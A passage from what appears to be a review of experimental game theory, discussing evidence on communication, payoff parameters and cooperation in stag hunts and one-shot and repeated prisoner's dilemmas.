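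People may not need to send the message. In *Pre-play communication with forgone costly messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2025), players could pay to send one before a stag hunt. A moderate cost greatly reduced the number of messages without noticeably reducing coordination. The most common result was that players hunted stag without sending a message.

Messages also help people coordinate on stag when they don't know the payoffs. Hallers-Haalboom, de Jaegher and colleagues (2025), in *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, had 127 pairs of students play 40 rounds and work out the payoffs as they went. Mutual stag became more common over time only among pairs who could communicate. If partners can't talk, a student who tries stag while her partner plays hare learns only that stag did badly, so she may be playing hare when her partner tries stag. But these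 students kept the same partner, so the experiment tests how pairs learn rather than where a population settles.

A player gains by breaking a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but Agranov cites earlier work in which communication helped people cooperate in symmetric social dilemmas. In *When words fail*, Spencer and Russell (2025) let players communicate in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma only by choosing from a few short statements, and found that players cooperated more without communication. The limited choice of statements might explain the difference, though the two findings come from different settings.

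### Why do people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma?

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combines 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. In the 29 sessions where people played with strangers, which came from 16 papers, the average cooperation rate was 37%. Arigapudi and colleagues compare three explanations for this rate.

One explanation is that people learn from small samples, in which a lucky meeting can make cooperation look like the better action. A model of this learning predicts between 24% and 33% cooperation when people try each action two or three times and the payoffs make this mistake possible.

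Noisy choice is another possible explanation. Under the logit rule, the running prisoner's dilemma example settles at 37% cooperation only if the noise parameter η is about 2.6. At that cooperation rate, defecting yields 1.37 more than cooperating, so η would have to be almost twice the payoff difference.

People may also care about their partners. Someone who dislikes being better off than a cooperative partner, or wants to return a kindness, might cooperate even though defecting earns more money. The money payoffs then leave out part of what the players value. Including it could make mutual cooperation an equilibrium and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

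The explanations differ in which payoffs should affect cooperation. Mengel found that cooperation in one-shot games fell as the risk of cooperating against a defector rose, but was unrelated to the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Learning from small samples predicts roughly this pattern. If choice is noisy, both risk and temptation should reduce cooperation. If people care about cooperative partners, temptation should reduce it, while risk could raise or lower it.

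But the pattern itself may not be reliable. Mengel measured risk as (P − S)/P, temptation as (T − R)/T and the efficiency of cooperation as (R − P)/R. In the running example these are 1, 0.4 and about 0.67. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 73 games from Mengel's data and found that only 36 met both standard conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Across all 73 games, cooperation is about 2.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the risk measure. Across the 36 games, it is only 0.5 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

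Differences between laboratories can also distort comparisons of old experiments. Gächter, Lee and colleagues therefore ran three new experiments with 1,993 participants for *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024). The two main experiments used eight games that varied risk, temptation and efficiency independently.

Risk had no significant effect in any of them. Higher temptation clearly reduced cooperation when each person played all eight games, but not when each person played only one. Perhaps people noticed temptation more when they could see it change. The one consistent result was that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation was much better than mutual defection.

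These results weaken the case for learning from samples, which had rested partly on Mengel's pattern. The participants also received no feedback between games, and those in the last experiment made only one decision, so they could have compared the results of both actions only by drawing on experience from outside the laboratory. Concern for the partner, or for what the two could achieve together, fits the effect of efficiency better. But noisy choice could also contribute, and the experiments don't measure how much each explanation matters.

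Dal Bó and Fréchette note in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that, in earlier work, cooperation in one-shot games also tends to decline when people play repeatedly with new partners. Many people therefore start by cooperating but stop when others defect. This agrees with the prediction that a mixed population moves toward defection, although a 37% average would poorly describe the state it is approaching.

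### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Dal Bó and Fréchette varied the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the chance of another round. Where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as people gained experience. They conclude that cooperation develops with experience only where it can be part of an equilibrium.

It isn't enough, however. A 2018 survey by the same two economists, which Dal Bó and colleagues summarise, combined experiments from fifteen articles and calculated the basin of attraction of grim against always defecting for each game. When grim wasn't risk dominant, few people cooperated in the first round, and the size of the basin made little difference. When grim was risk dominant, cooperation rose with the size of its basin.

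With the running payoffs, a 0.55 chance of another round makes grim an equilibrium but not risk dominant. The survey's pattern suggests that people would cooperate little at that chance, and that raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase cooperation substantially. The same pattern appeared when people played 16 stag hunts on one screen. How often they hunted stag depended much less on the size of stag's basin of attraction when hare was risk dominant than when stag was. People who played a single stag hunt often coordinated on stag even when hare was risk dominant, so risk dominance may predict behaviour better in a repeated prisoner's dilemma reduced to a stag hunt than in an actual stag hunt played alone.

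Even in games that favour cooperation, some people consistently attempt it and others don't. Researchers have had little success linking this difference to personal characteristics. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose stag in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. They interpret this as a sign that some people are less easily put off by uncertainty about a partner. We would expect this correlation if both games require a similar kind of trust, but it could also reflect optimism about other people.

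How a group plays one game doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) had people play indefinitely repeated versions of both games with anonymous, randomly changing partners. Groups that had learned to hunt stag didn't go on to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperation was possible in equilibrium. Groups that had learned to defect didn't go on to hunt hare in the stag hunt. A group's shared expectations may depend more on the current game than a person's willingness to take risks does.

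Playing both games with the same partner can lead to worse outcomes. In theory, a player could deter defection in the prisoner's dilemma by threatening to hunt hare in the stag hunt. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues tested this by having people play both games in every round. Players punished across games too seldom to prevent defection. This punishment also disrupted coordination on stag, and pairs ended up with low payoffs more often.
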